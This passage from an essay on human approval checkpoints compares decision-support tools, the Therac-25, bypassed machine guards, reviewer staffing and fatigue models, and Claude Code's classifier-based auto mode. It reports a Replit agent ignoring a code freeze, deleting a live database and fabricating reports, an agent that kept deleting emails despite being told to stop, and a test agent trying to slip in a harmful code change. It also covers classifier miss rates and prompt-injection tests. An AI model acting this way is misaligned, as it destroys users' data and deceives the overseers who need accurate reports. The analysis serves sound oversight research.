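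The workers also kept the tool from widening the racial gap in screening decisions. At the same overall rate of investigation, the tool alone would have screened in 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls, while the workers screened in 62% and 53%. Their gap of nine percentage points was no smaller than before the tool was introduced.

### Discretion at the Swedish employment service

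Reviewers can also disagree freely and make the results worse. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses an algorithm that predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work. It recommends a support programme for people with poor prospects and independent job search for the others. Caseworkers make the final decision but must record a reason when they depart from a recommendation for a specific programme.

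Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used 2022 data to compare caseworkers' decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the algorithm. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting, and the service assigns caseworkers to the meetings roughly at random. This means that caseworkers see similar people on average, and differences in results reflect the caseworkers' decisions.

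Nobody can observe whether a person who joined a programme would have found a job without it, so Rambjer looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search alone. Suppose two caseworkers each leave 60 out of 100 people without a programme. If more of the first caseworker's 60 find jobs, she was better at reserving the programmes for people who needed them. Caseworkers vary in how many people they send to programmes, and Rambjer used this variation to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had sent the same share of people.

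The employment rate among people searching alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers than it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often were also less likely to be in work overall.

Poor judgment of people's job prospects does not fully explain this. When caseworkers recorded good prospects as the reason for sending people to search alone, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted places towards people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born but did not change among immigrants.

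The loss was small, and a caseworker may have had a legitimate aim that employment figures do not capture. But a manager who read only the log would have seen people disagreeing with the software and giving their reasons, which looks like effective oversight.

### What the reviewers had to work with

The five workplaces differed in the information reviewers had, and in what it took to disagree:

| | Information besides the software's result | What disagreeing involved | What reviewers did |
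|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The command and the user's knowledge of the project | One click, but an interruption to the work | Refused 3% of prompts |
| Polish job centres | An interview of about five minutes | A written justification that the ministry could check | Changed 0.58% of categories |
| Cigna, as reported | Patient files that doctors did not have to open | Leaving the batch process to read a file | Signed denials in 1.2 seconds on average |
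| Allegheny County | The call itself and the county's full records | A supervisor's approval, only to close the highest-risk cases | Made up for many scores that were too low |
| Swedish employment service | A remote meeting with the jobseeker | A recorded reason in some cases | Departed from the algorithm, with slightly worse results |

Allegheny's workers had two sources of information that did not depend on the displayed score. They heard the caller's account, which the tool ignored, and they could look up the correct family history in the county's database even when the tool had read it as zero. Fogliato and colleagues think that this access, and the time to use it, may have been important. Cigna's doctors could also have opened the patient files, but at 1.2 seconds per claim they had no time to read them.

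The tool also gave no explanation for its score, which may have helped oversight, even though better explanations are often proposed as a way to improve it. A list of the factors behind each score could have exposed the zeros, but Fogliato and colleagues point out that workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

Having to give a reason does not by itself prevent people from disagreeing, since Swedish caseworkers had to give reasons and still disagreed. In Poland, the requirement was combined with very short interviews, an explicit warning and fear of supervisors. An organisation that wants to record its reviewers' reasons could ask for them on a random sample of all decisions, including approvals, so that disagreeing would not take more work than agreeing.

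The workers' role may also have mattered, because it is easier to approve someone else's decision without thinking about the case than to make your own that way. For most calls in Allegheny, the tool displayed a number and the worker still had to decide what to do. Cigna's doctors and Claude Code's users received a finished proposal and only had to click to approve it.

Sweden's caseworkers also met the person concerned and had room to disagree, so those conditions are not enough for good decisions. The caseworkers may have lacked feedback. After the meeting, a local office takes over anyone who joins a programme, and people who search for work alone have no personal caseworker, so a caseworker who misjudges someone's prospects may never find out. Rambjer did not test this explanation, but it fits the experiment in which programmers found more hidden faults after learning which of their earlier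 solutions had worked.

Experience is the hardest advantage to preserve. Many of Allegheny's workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed and could read the raw records. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether people who started later would have noticed the same errors. The county could find out by comparing the two groups on calls where the tool showed the wrong score, if it recorded when each worker was trained.

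## Incidents at human checkpoints

Logs and experiments show how reviewers perform on average, while a detailed incident report can show which part of a veto point failed. The cases below test the conditions for a real decision set out at the start: the action can't happen without the person's approval, and she has independent information, time to use it, and the ability to refuse without penalty. Several cases involve no AI, but in all of them people relied on a machine that was wrong or on a barrier that could be bypassed.

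### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six people, according to *Medical Devices* by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The machine treated patients with either X-rays or electrons. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger beam, and a turntable has to first move the right equipment into its path. If the beam and the turntable don't match, the patient can receive a lethal dose.

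*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The program had already begun to set up the machine, and it applied the correction to one part but not to another. The screen showed "beam ready", so she switched the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It displayed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of the intended 202, and she pressed the key to proceed.

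The patient had felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed it. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the 180 rads prescribed. He died of complications five months later.

The machine had waited for the operator's permission to continue, with no time limit, but she had no independent information on which to decide. The beam had overloaded the sensors behind the dose display, so it showed a tiny dose instead of an enormous one, which suggested that the patient still needed most of his treatment. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Leveson and Turner argue that operators cannot be made responsible for checking a machine unless they have some way to detect its errors.

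The design also made it easy to continue after Malfunction 54. Some faults required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after this one she needed only one keystroke. The machine often paused, and until then the pauses had caused only delay. AECL had weakened another check before it installed the first unit. Operators were supposed to type in the treatment data a second time at the console so that the computer could compare the two entries. When they complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article. The computer could then report data as "verified" when the operator had only copied it. A payments officer who has to type in account numbers from invoices would probably ask for a similar shortcut.

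Experience seems to have helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County, but it made this accident more likely, because the fault appeared only when someone edited the data quickly, as a practised operator does. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault, and the centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator treated a second patient, who received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to recreate the error, and needed practice before he could type fast enough.

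An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, when a new class of students began to use it. He traced this to the unusual ways the students edited the data. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for the same protection.

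The two machines differed in other ways, but the same fault blew fuses on one and killed patients on the other. The fuses probably also helped hide the fault, because a blown fuse gives little reason to suspect the software. If a company plans to remove an approval step because it has never stopped anything serious, it should first check what the step has stopped.

In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that halts the beam after a single unsafe pulse, whatever the software does. Correcting the Tyler fault alone would not have been enough, because a different software error had caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, that January. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In a 30-year retrospective,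 *The Therac-25*, Leveson wrote that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Bypassed machine guards

AECL left out interlocks when it designed the machine. In factories, workers often disable them later, which makes it possible to take actions the interlocks are supposed to block. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that safety experts in the German survey mentioned earlier estimated that 14% of protective devices were bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety engineers employed by the companies put the total at just under a third, according to DGUV, the federation of German accident insurers.

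Inspectors also documented 202 actual cases of bypassed devices. Bypassing a device took about 12 minutes on average, and most of the machines were fairly new. When workers had disabled a device for one task, they left it disabled during automatic operation in 69% of cases. Nearly 60% of the companies tolerated the practice. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2, while the machines' operators, who had worked that way many times without being hurt, rated it at 2.5.

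Many workers bypassed a guard because they could not do the job with it in place. One company used a computer-controlled milling machine to finish large moulds to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The worker had to guide the cutter to its starting point by eye, but could not see well enough through the window in the closed door. With the door open, the machine allowed at most 50 revolutions per minute, but the cutter needed at least 5,000 to avoid breaking when it touched the metal. DGUV's *Handlungsempfehlungen*, the report's recommendations, describe a similar conflict on lathes, where the limit was also 50 revolutions per minute and common tasks required 500 to 1,000 or more.

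The machine maker Deckel Maho added an operating mode for tasks like that worker's, where better training would not have made the cutter visible. A trained worker selects the mode with a key and can then run the machine with the door open. The machine runs at reduced speeds, which it monitors, and automatic tool changes stay off. In DGUV's *Anmerkungen zu den Ergebnissen der Studie aus Sicht der Industrie*, a chapter of industry comments, the company says it now hardly ever finds bypassed guards on machines with this mode.

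That is a manufacturer's observation about its own product, and part of the improvement is a matter of definition, because the worker still stands at an open door near a moving tool but now has permission to do so. The new mode is safer than a disabled interlock because it limits speed and access, though Deckel Maho admits it cannot prevent customers from using the mode when they don't need it. KAN's *"Process observation" operating mode*, from the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, treats the mode as a last resort. It reports that companies often asked for the mode too hastily, when a technical alternative would have let them work under the normal rules.

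A newer survey of 839 people, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 27% of machines between 2020 and 2022. This does not establish a decline from the older figure of 37%, which counted devices rather than machines and covered only metalworking. In wood and metal companies, the new estimate was 40% of machines. Respondents said workers bypassed movable guards far more often than devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but don't block the view.

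The survey also compared companies where a manager had known about a bypassed safeguard with companies where none had:

| | A manager knew | No manager knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bypassed safeguards | 33% | 23% |
| Machines with permanently bypassed safeguards | 11% | 6% |
| Companies with an accident caused by bypassing | 37% | 18% |

DGUV sees this comparison as a sign that managers have a huge influence on safety. Managers probably do have some influence, but the comparison exaggerates it, because they are more likely to know about bypassing where it is more common or has led to a serious accident.

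KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) advises manufacturers first to remove the incentive to bypass a safety device, then to make bypassing harder, and finally to have the machine detect it. The same order makes sense for AI agents. Developers who switch off approval prompts in coding tools are often trying to finish ordinary work, as the milling machine operator was. If an employer only locks the setting, developers may move the work to a tool without prompts. The employer would do better to find out which prompts interrupt harmless work, remove those, and then enforce the rest.

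### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change code without permission, but it deleted his live database.

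The most basic condition failed, because the deletion did not need Lemkin's approval. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, which had working access to the live data. The agent never asked him about the deletion, so it did not matter how carefully he would have reviewed a request.

Lemkin then relied on the agent for information about the damage. By his account, reported in SFist (2025), it fabricated reports and user data and told him that he could not recover the database. But Replit's documentation, as The Stack points out, described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Lemkin later said the rollback had worked. The agent also produced an apology saying it had "panicked". Much of the press coverage focused on this apology, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

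Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that after the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also said it was working on a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without letting it make any. Separation protects the live data even from an agent that ignores its instructions, and it would have hindered Lemkin's work little, since most development work can use a copy of the data.

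Yan recounts a similar incident in which an AI safety researcher had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Both her approval rule and her attempt to interrupt depended on the agent obeying what she wrote. A stop control outside the agent, such as one that cuts off its access to the mailbox, would not have depended on its obedience.

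### Several signatures at Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept funds in a wallet that required several authorized people to sign each transfer. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from that wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The signers' screens showed what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, and they signed it. The order they actually signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

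The order had the approvals the rule required, and the signatures were genuine. But the signers lacked independent information, because they all relied on the same outside software to display the order, and the thieves had tampered with that software. Checking the amount and the recipient on the screen would not have helped, because both were false.

The shared screen also cancelled the benefit of having several signers. If each of three people independently catches 60% of false orders, about 6% will get past all three. But when all three see the same convincing but false screen, the third signature adds almost no protection. The m-of-n rules described earlier require a minimum number of approvers, but do not require them to have separate sources of information. Tying each approval to the exact order would not have helped either, because the signatures already matched the order the system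 carried out.

Bybit's signers could have checked the order on the separate devices that held their signing keys, but such devices often showed complicated orders as code that few people can read. To be a useful check, a second display has to come from a different supplier and state the order's effect in plain words, for example that it changes who controls the wallet. Even then, people have to read the display each time, though almost every order will match.

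Lack of time does not seem to have been the problem, since a routine transfer between a company's own wallets can usually wait an hour while somebody checks it on another system. That delay is minor compared with the risk, particularly because no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

### Two refusals that mattered

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

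Petrov barely had enough time to assess the warning, and could use it only because he already knew what to look for. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not yet have detected missiles so far away. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Bainbridge's point about skills applies here, since an officer who had only learned to pass on the computer's result would have had no basis for questioning it.

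The decision to launch belonged to the Soviet leadership, so Petrov was not a veto point in the strict sense. Nobody can know what the leadership would have done if he had confirmed the warning, but it would have had only minutes to decide, and tensions were very high. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

Petrov also could not count on escaping punishment for refusing to report an attack. His superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He believed they could not reward him without embarrassing the people responsible for the faulty system. He refused anyway, but he thought some of his colleagues, who, unlike him, had only military training, might have reported an attack. A country that relies on officers to refuse in such cases needs whoever is on duty to do so.

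In July 2026, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get a harmful change into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The refusal blocked the change because it needed the maintainer's approval, but AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended narrowly on human vigilance rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

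### Missing cases and hindsight

Refusals like these rarely become public. A company whose payments officer rejects a forged invoice probably tells nobody, while an approved one may lead to a police report, a lawsuit and a newspaper article. Petrov's decision remained secret until the 1990s. A collection of published incidents will therefore make human reviewers look worse than they are, and no one can calculate a catch rate from it. The Replit case shows that an agent can ignore a freeze, but not how often agents do so, because users rarely post about a freeze that held.

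Many failures go unrecorded. The German insurers commissioned their first survey partly because accident reports did not systematically record whether someone had bypassed a guard. In the newer survey, 27% of respondents knew of a near miss caused by bypassing, about as many as knew of an accident. DGUV notes that near misses usually attract little attention because nobody was hurt. A company could find near misses in its own logs, for example by looking for payments that one officer approved and a second then stopped.

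Investigators may settle on the wrong cause of a failure. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, which an independent firm later ruled out. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL had blamed a faulty switch, though it couldn't reproduce the failure. It then told customers that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer by one measure. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns, the hospital's staff dismissed an overdose partly because of that assurance. An early report on an AI incident may be equally unreliable, especially if it comes from the company that sold the system.

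Hindsight also distorts the cases. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told different groups different endings. People tended to judge that the ending they were given had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Anyone who reads about Tyler today knows that "Malfunction 54" meant an overdose. The operator knew only that the machine paused often and that no pause had ever hurt anyone. If she had refused to continue after every pause, many patients would have waited for treatment they needed.

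The same caution applies to good outcomes. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack. If the United States had planned a small first strike against the Soviet leadership, the same reasoning would have delayed the response, and historians might now cite him as someone who wrongly distrusted a machine. To judge a reviewer fairly, investigators should reconstruct what she could see at the time and compare it with similar cases where nothing went wrong. At Tyler, that would mean examining the earlier pauses as well as the two that preceded a death.

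## How human review scales

The operator in Tyler had one machine and one patient to watch. A company may run thousands of AI agents that all ask for permission, and even at a minute per request, it soon needs more reviewers than it employs. It can then hire more people, send reviewers fewer requests or let software make some of the decisions.

### Staffing arithmetic

The number of reviewers a company needs at any moment is the number of requests per hour times the minutes per review, divided by 60. If 10,000 agents each raise one request an hour and each request takes a minute to judge, the company needs about 167 people reviewing at all times. If the agents run day and night and each person reviews for six hours a day, it needs about 667 people, not counting extra staff to cover weekends and holidays.

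At that rate, a job that ran all 10,000 agents for four days would require 16,000 hours of review, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person.

Even 167 reviewers would be too few, because requests arrive in bursts. In a standard queueing model, if reviews take one minute on average and a lone reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average request waits nine minutes before its review starts. A large team handles bursts better, but if it has no spare capacity, its backlog keeps growing, and reviewers have to rush or leave agents idle.

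Suppose software escalates only 1% of 10,000 hourly requests and lets the rest proceed. Two people can review the 100 escalated requests each hour, but the overall catch rate is then the share of harmful requests that the software escalates multiplied by the share of those that the reviewers refuse. If ten of the 10,000 requests are harmful, the software escalates eight of them, and the reviewers refuse 60% of those eight, about five are stopped, while perfect reviewers would stop only eight.

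The length of an agent's task matters as well. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said in December 2026 that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). This assumes that a single error ruins the task and that nobody corrects it. Garman was introducing Greenlight, a product that uses automated reasoning to check mathematically whether an action obeys a rule. Such a check needs no reviewer and isn't affected by fatigue. It can establish that a payment is below a limit, but not that the invoice is genuine.

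### Adding reviewers

If each of *n* reviewers independently catches a share *c* of harmful requests, and one refusal is enough to block a request, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives an example in which reviewers each catch 70%, so two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%. The gain is much smaller with weak reviewers. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, two reviewers would catch about 25%, and it would take 16 to match the automated check's 89%. For the 10,000 agents, that would require almost 2,700 people working at any moment.

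False refusals add up in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, 16 independent reviewers would together block 56% of them. The agent would be nearly impossible to work with, and its users would soon look for a way around the reviewers.

The formula also assumes that people and software make unrelated errors, but they often miss the same things. Under that assumption, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70% would together miss only 6%. If the person caught just half of the hazards that the assistant missed, 15% would get through. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so the two together catch 89.6%, compared with the 90.5% that the formula predicts. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few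 commands overall.

Shared causes of failure matter more as the individual checks improve. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers several safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If ten such techniques fail independently, all of them will fail together once in ten billion cases. But if some event, such as the false screen at Bybit, has a 1% chance of disabling all ten at once, the risk that they all fail is about 1%, and adding an eleventh technique will hardly change it.

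### Sagan's argument against more guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce.

He gave three reasons, which the design researcher Don Norman illustrates in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The first is common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats every backup. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. The second is shirking. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. The third is overcompensation,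 as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. A company with two approvers might likewise let its agent propose larger payments.

Sagan's common-mode problem includes insiders, since any new guard might be working for the attackers. This risk is smaller for approvals, because a dishonest third approver cannot authorise a payment alone when three signatures are required, whereas a dishonest guard may be able to let attackers in. Extra approvers are more likely to reduce safety through shirking and overcompensation.

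How much shirking matters depends on numbers that Sagan had to assume. In his model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed that assumption so that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. Combining the guards with the formula above gives:

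| Effect of each additional guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Minus 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% |
| Multiplied by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiplied by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Bunn found no public data that could show which of these curves is correct. He considered multiplication more plausible because people who run guarded sites evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. He recommended measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan's later computer simulation, in *How a System Backfires*, supported Sagan on common-mode failure. In it, shirking made the extra guards inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode failures, but overcompensation alone did not reduce security. The simulation was built largely on Sagan's hypotheses,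 so it cannot show how real guards behave.

Experiments give some idea of how strong shirking is. In two studies cited by Cymek, pairs who monitored an autopilot detected no more failures than individuals did. In another, on a simulated chemical plant, people with a partner checked so much less that the pair together made no more checks than one person alone.

Cymek's participants searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists look for tumours. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither inspector slacked. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent significantly less time on the images. In both versions, pairs still found more targets than individuals. Two reviewers are therefore probably worth having for important requests, particularly if the second cannot see the first one's answer. However, the formula gives the most that a company can expect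 from equally able reviewers.

### Turan's fatigue model

More reviewers can weaken one another, and more requests can weaken a single reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the second effect. Software gives each action of a coding agent a risk score, and a person reviews every action above a threshold. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that she catches a dangerous action in front of her, is

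*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions at different thresholds. He had labelled 83 of the actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

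| Capacity *C* | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, escalating every action is worse than escalating about two thirds of them. An extra request helps if the action is dangerous, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. But each request also tires her for all later ones, and a request about a harmless action does nothing else. When she reviews all 125 actions with a capacity of 25, about half reach her after her reliability has dropped to the minimum.

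This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan acknowledges is an assumption. He calls for a study to measure it in real people. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they caught about 17% at the start, while the model's reviewer starts out catching everything. The model also has no breaks or shift changes. If five people with a capacity of 25 each shared the 125 actions equally, under the model none of them would tire and they would catch everything, so the same equation could support hiring more reviewers.

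Escalating two thirds of actions should not become a target either. Turan chose hard cases, so two thirds of the actions he used were dangerous, and the scoring software was so weak that it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the harmless ones too. In ordinary work, most actions are harmless, so the best share to escalate is likely to be much lower.

People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe, compared with 45 for the "cautious" one. He limits his argument to such contested judgments. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, he would compare the software's and the person's predictions with it and use whichever predicts better. But a payments officer can get tired, so a bank would have to measure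 her accuracy at the end of a shift as well as at the start.

### Four ways to reduce the load

Every method of sending people fewer requests takes some decisions away from them:

| Method | What a person still decides | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible actions | Whether each of these actions goes ahead | Any action that the rules class as reversible |
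| Approval of plans | Whether the goal and the approach are acceptable | How the agent carries out each step |
| Sampling | Whether each sampled action was acceptable | Any action outside the sample |
| Automated review with human fallback | What to do when the software keeps blocking the agent | Any action that the software allows |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions is arguably the best way to keep a real veto point, since a person still authorises the actions that nobody can undo. It should also help reviewers concentrate, because a larger share of what they see will deserve refusal. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* similarly recommends that hospitals require a second nurse mainly in higher-risk situations. The review found that nurses under time pressure already skip double checks they consider unimportant. Staff will make these choices themselves, probably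 inconsistently, if their organisation doesn't decide which checks to drop.

It is hard to decide which actions are irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to a competitor. Whether an action is reversible may also depend on facts that the agent has wrong. Anthropic describes agents that mistook a shared resource for a test copy. A rule that relies on the agent's own description would let an agent delete such a resource without review, so the rule should depend on where the data is and whether a backup exists.

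Approving a plan lets one decision cover many actions. If a plan covers 50 actions and takes five minutes to read, the 10,000 agents need about 17 reviewers at a time instead of 167. Users also seem to engage with plans, since they reject plans far more often than single commands. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The agent may depart from the plan after an error, or a step may do more than its description suggested. Plan approval is much safer if software enforces limits the reviewer has seen, such as which folders the agent may change and how much it may spend.

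A related method is to review finished work in batches. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro, a maker of self-driving technology, let research agents run overnight and find completed code changes ready for review in the morning. The engineers can still reject the code, but any other actions the agents took overnight have already happened.

Sampling takes little reviewer time and measures quality well, which is why Utah uses it for the last stage of its prescribing pilots. But it offers little protection against a single serious mistake. Reviewers must check about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 1,000. At 100 an hour, that takes 30 hours, in which the 10,000 agents would perform 300,000 actions and repeat the fault about 300 times. The sample should be random, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer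 will inspect could hide harmful behaviour.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the classifier-based setting described earlier, combines automated review with human fallback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning to remove outdated lines of development from a software project.

The agent first reads files and searches the project. The program allows this because these tools cannot change anything. It also allows any tool that matches a narrow rule the user has set. If the agent then edits a file inside the project folder, the program allows the edit because the user can review the change in the project's version history. Neither step needs approval from a person or the classifier.

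Next the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The program sends this command to the classifier, as it does with all other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, a second stage rechecks the same information, reasoning step by step. Here it should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

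The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The program removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because these could contain hostile instructions. A separate filter checks those contents and warns the agent. With this material removed, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

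After a block, the agent receives the reason and is told to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. For example, it might list the branches and ask the user which ones to delete. The user also regains control after repeated blocks. If the agent has no screen on which to ask, the program fails closed by ending the session.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic chose to accept more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, without involving users in the decision.

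In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, because it did not check whether the apparent permission covered the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do so. Manual approval would have given the user a chance to say she hadn't meant that, but in auto mode the action can proceed without asking her if the classifier interprets her request too broadly.

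The fallback does not help with these cases, because it starts only after the classifier has blocked something. If one in 1,000 of the 10,000 hourly actions were harmful and the classifier missed 17% of those, about 40 harmful actions a day would go through without human review. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, its miss rate on deliberately designed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

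In another test, Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had hired, tried to hijack agents through text planted in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The test is therefore weak evidence for auto mode, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and left it almost nothing to catch.

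### Replacing reviewers or supporting them

Anthropic argues that automated review works better than what people do in practice when asked to approve an action. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, agrees that people are the weak point. In The Next Web's article on Amazon's doubts about human oversight, he compares reviewers to emergency room nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually miss a real emergency. He says people who approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

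Amazon's alternative, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", gives every agent its own identity and records on whose behalf it acts. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. This responsibility should make people more careful about what they deploy, and the limits can stop an action before it does harm. But being responsible for an agent does not let a person decide whether each action goes ahead. She may have to answer for an action she never saw, which is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

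Amazon has also kept human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company required additional reviews by senior engineers after a series of outages, some of which internal documents linked to code changes made with AI. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. AWS also gives its customers detailed instructions for building human approval steps. Brandwine's objection is strongest against having people approve a stream of small actions all day, which is not what the senior engineers do.

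Mitchell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. If reviewers fail because companies give them too many requests, too little context and no rest, companies should change the work. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Companies should also plant known errors, and when a reviewer misses one, respond with a break, a change of task or retraining.

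Developers use people's approvals to improve their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers may train agents to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. These approvals could also distort an automated reviewer if its developer used them as examples of good decisions.

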